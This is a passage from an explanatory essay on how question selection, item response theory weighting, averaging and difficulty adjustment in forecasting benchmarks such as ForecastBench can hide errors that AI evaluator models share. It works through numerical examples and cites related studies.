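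How much a blind spot matters also depends on what people use the evaluators for. A blind spot that affects 5% of the questions from a general calendar might affect half of the questions that an infrastructure ministry asks. If researchers know what work the evaluators will do, they should draw the random sample from it.

A good plan uses both random and targeted samples. Researchers can look for unexpected patterns in the random sample, then write new targeted questions to test them.

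Researchers can also combine the two samples into one estimate if they record each question's chance of selection. They would then weight each question by how many decisions on the calendar it represents, which is two for a decision that had a 50% chance of selection and 50 for one that had a 2% chance. This weighting restores the calendar's true proportions, but it can't help with types of decision that had no chance of selection.

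### Questions that every evaluator gets wrong

Benchmark designers often want questions that separate strong models from weak ones. Choosing questions for that purpose removes much of the evidence of shared blind spots.

Choosing only questions on which the evaluators disagree is the clearest example of how selection can hide shared errors. Suppose that five evaluators answer 100 questions. On 70 they agree and are right, on 20 their forecasts differ by more than 0.2, and on the remaining ten they all forecast about 0.9 when the right probability is 0.6. Keeping only the 20 would discard all ten shared errors and make the evaluators look more independent than they are.

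Item response theory leads to a similar loss by a less obvious route. Psychologists developed the theory to analyse exams, where some questions reveal more about a student's ability than others. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that someone with ability θ answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The amount that an answer reveals about ability is

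information = a² × P(1 − P)

If a question has a = 2 and a difficulty of 0, half of the students with an ability of 0 answer it correctly, and the information is 1. If the difficulty is 3, only about one in 400 of them does, and the information falls to about 0.01. An exam designer would drop the harder question because nearly every student at that level fails it.

Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, adapted item response theory to probability forecasts. They based their measure of a forecaster's expertise on a sum of Brier scores that gives more weight to questions that separate good forecasters from poor ones. They fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Expertise estimated from the first three years predicted people's accuracy in the fourth year better than their plain Brier scores did. The method therefore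 works well for identifying good forecasters, which is its intended purpose.

But Bo and colleagues require *a* to be positive, so the model cannot represent a question on which better forecasters tend to do worse. It can at best set *a* close to zero, which gives the question almost no weight. These questions may be among the most valuable for testing AI evaluators, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree on their errors more than average models do. If the strongest evaluators have all learned the same sophisticated mistake, weaker ones may avoid it because they haven't learned enough to make it.

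Prophet Arena offers a score that gives more weight to events that distinguish strong predictors from weak ones, and its team might make this score the default once it has enough data (Li, 2025, *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*). This weighting could make the ranking more reliable, but it would give events on which every model fails even less influence than they have in a plain average.

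A statistical model can also misclassify a shared error. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* applies item response theory to forecasts of quantities. Its model gives each question a term, labeled irreducible uncertainty, for how far forecasts tend to lie from the outcome. Each forecaster has only an ability term, which affects how widely the errors spread. If every forecaster overestimated next month's inflation by the same amount, the model would count the overestimate as the question's irreducible uncertainty, even if a simple calculation could have corrected it.

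Researchers can keep the questions that every evaluator fails and still use the theory to rank evaluators, as long as they calculate signed errors with equal weights inside each class. But they shouldn't build a set only from past failures, because many of those will have been unlucky outcomes.

A better criterion for choosing among many pending questions is the gap between the evaluators' average forecast and a reference forecast. It favours questions on which the evaluators agree with each other but not with an outside source, and it doesn't depend on the outcome. However, some of the largest gaps will come from mistakes in the reference. If the reference's errors vary as much as the evaluators' shared errors, about half of the average gap on the chosen questions will come from the reference's errors. A second panel or the eventual outcomes would show how much of the gap remains.

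### How an average hides the mix

An average score over a mixed set depends on how much weight each kind of question gets. ForecastBench calculates separate scores for market and data-series questions and weights them equally. As Dominus points out, 57 resolved market questions therefore carry the same weight in the superforecasters' score as 521 data-series questions. Each market question counts about as much as nine data-series questions.

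The count of 521 also overstates the evidence on data series. The superforecasters answered 200 questions, of which 90 came from markets, so the other 110 must have produced all 521 results by resolving on several dates each. If results from the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 521 results carry about as much information as 245 independent questions, and less if results for related series are also correlated.

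The weighting can change who comes out ahead. An early results table from ForecastBench (2025) covers 422 data-series results and 76 market questions. When the two kinds were weighted equally, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the public were almost level. Weighting every result equally would have given Claude a clear lead, with 0.133 against the public's 0.143 (lower is better). Neither weighting is wrong, but someone who sees only the combined score can't tell how much it depends on the weights.

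Published scores can also change when the forecasts stay the same. The superforecasters made all their forecasts in July 2024, but Dominus found that their index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August as the average difficulty of the resolved questions changed.

Averaging over a whole question set can easily hide a shared bias. In the 600-question example, suppose that the evaluators' forecasts are 0.20 too high on the 60 thinly documented questions and correct on the other 540. The mean signed error for the whole set is only 0.02, which is below the smallest bias the set could reliably detect, about 0.055. Analyzing the 60 questions separately would probably reveal the bias.

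Biases in opposite directions can cancel out and look like perfect calibration. Suppose that evaluators forecast 30% on 100 data-series questions, of which 10 resolve Yes, and 30% on 100 event-calendar questions, of which 50 resolve Yes. Across the whole set, 60 of the 200 questions resolve Yes, which matches the 30% forecast. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, warn that the usual ways of splitting a Brier score into components such as calibration assume repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, so they don't carry over readily to tournaments that mix topics and horizons.

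### Adjusting for difficulty

To compare forecasters who answered different questions, ForecastBench subtracts each question's difficulty from their scores. For data-series questions, it estimates difficulty from all the forecasters' scores, and for market questions, from the market's Brier score. According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this adjustment in a simulation where the true ranking was known. The adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. Two other methods, which score forecasters against one another or against the market, reached 0.81 and 0.78. The adjustment therefore seems to be a good way to rank forecasters who answered different questions.

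But an error that every forecaster makes equally doesn't affect the ranking, so a method can recover the ranking perfectly and still miss the error. The table gives invented Brier scores for three models. On the affected questions, all three forecasts are 0.3 too high, which adds 0.09 to each expected score.

| Forecaster | Ordinary questions | Affected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.19 |
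| Model B | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Model C | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Average of the three models | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Expert panel | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If only the models answer the questions, the calculation treats the affected questions as 0.09 harder and subtracts that amount from every model's score, which removes the shared error from the results. Model A is then 0.02 better than average on both kinds of question, Model B is average and Model C is 0.02 worse.

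If the expert panel answers the same questions, the models' shared error shows up again in the adjusted scores, because the adjustment no longer attributes all of it to question difficulty. Model A matches the panel on ordinary questions but is 0.09 worse on the affected ones, so its adjusted score over equal numbers of both is 0.045 worse than the panel's.

A single difficulty-adjusted score doesn't show where the error lies. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put GPT-4.5's score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081. The gap of 0.02 could mean that GPT-4.5 was slightly worse on every question, or that it was just as good on three quarters of them and 0.08 worse on the rest. Forecasts about 0.28 too high would produce that 0.08 difference.

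On market questions, subtracting the market's Brier score from the evaluators' score reveals an error the evaluators share only if the traders don't make the same error. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and the evaluators forecast 0.9, which gives them an expected Brier score of 0.33. If the market price is 0.6, its expected score is 0.24, and the difference of 0.09 is due to the evaluators' error. If the market price is also 0.9, the difference is zero and the comparison doesn't show the error.

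Subtracting the market's score also overcorrects somewhat. Dominus found that when the market's score was worse on a question, the average forecaster's score worsened by only about two thirds as much. Forecasters therefore look better relative to the market on a set with many hard questions. The superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by less than 0.001, so this hardly affects the published comparison with them, but it could matter for a set designed to include hard questions.

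Comparing every evaluator with the market also leaves their ranking unchanged when they all answer the same questions, because anything that depends only on the question, including the market's score, adds the same amount to every evaluator's result. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus Research, shows this algebraically.

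The preprint instead measures how much a forecast improves a prediction that already uses the price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding a model's forecast raised the probability given to the actual outcome by only about 0.1% on average. For superforecasters, the increase was about 9%. The human figure comes from a single round and only 23 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the gap is real, nearly all the models share this weakness, and ranking them against one another could not have revealed it.

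Researchers can keep the adjustment from hiding shared errors by having an outside panel answer a random sample of questions from every class. The panel needs to cover every class because its forecasts on share prices can't show whether the models share a mistake about ceasefires.
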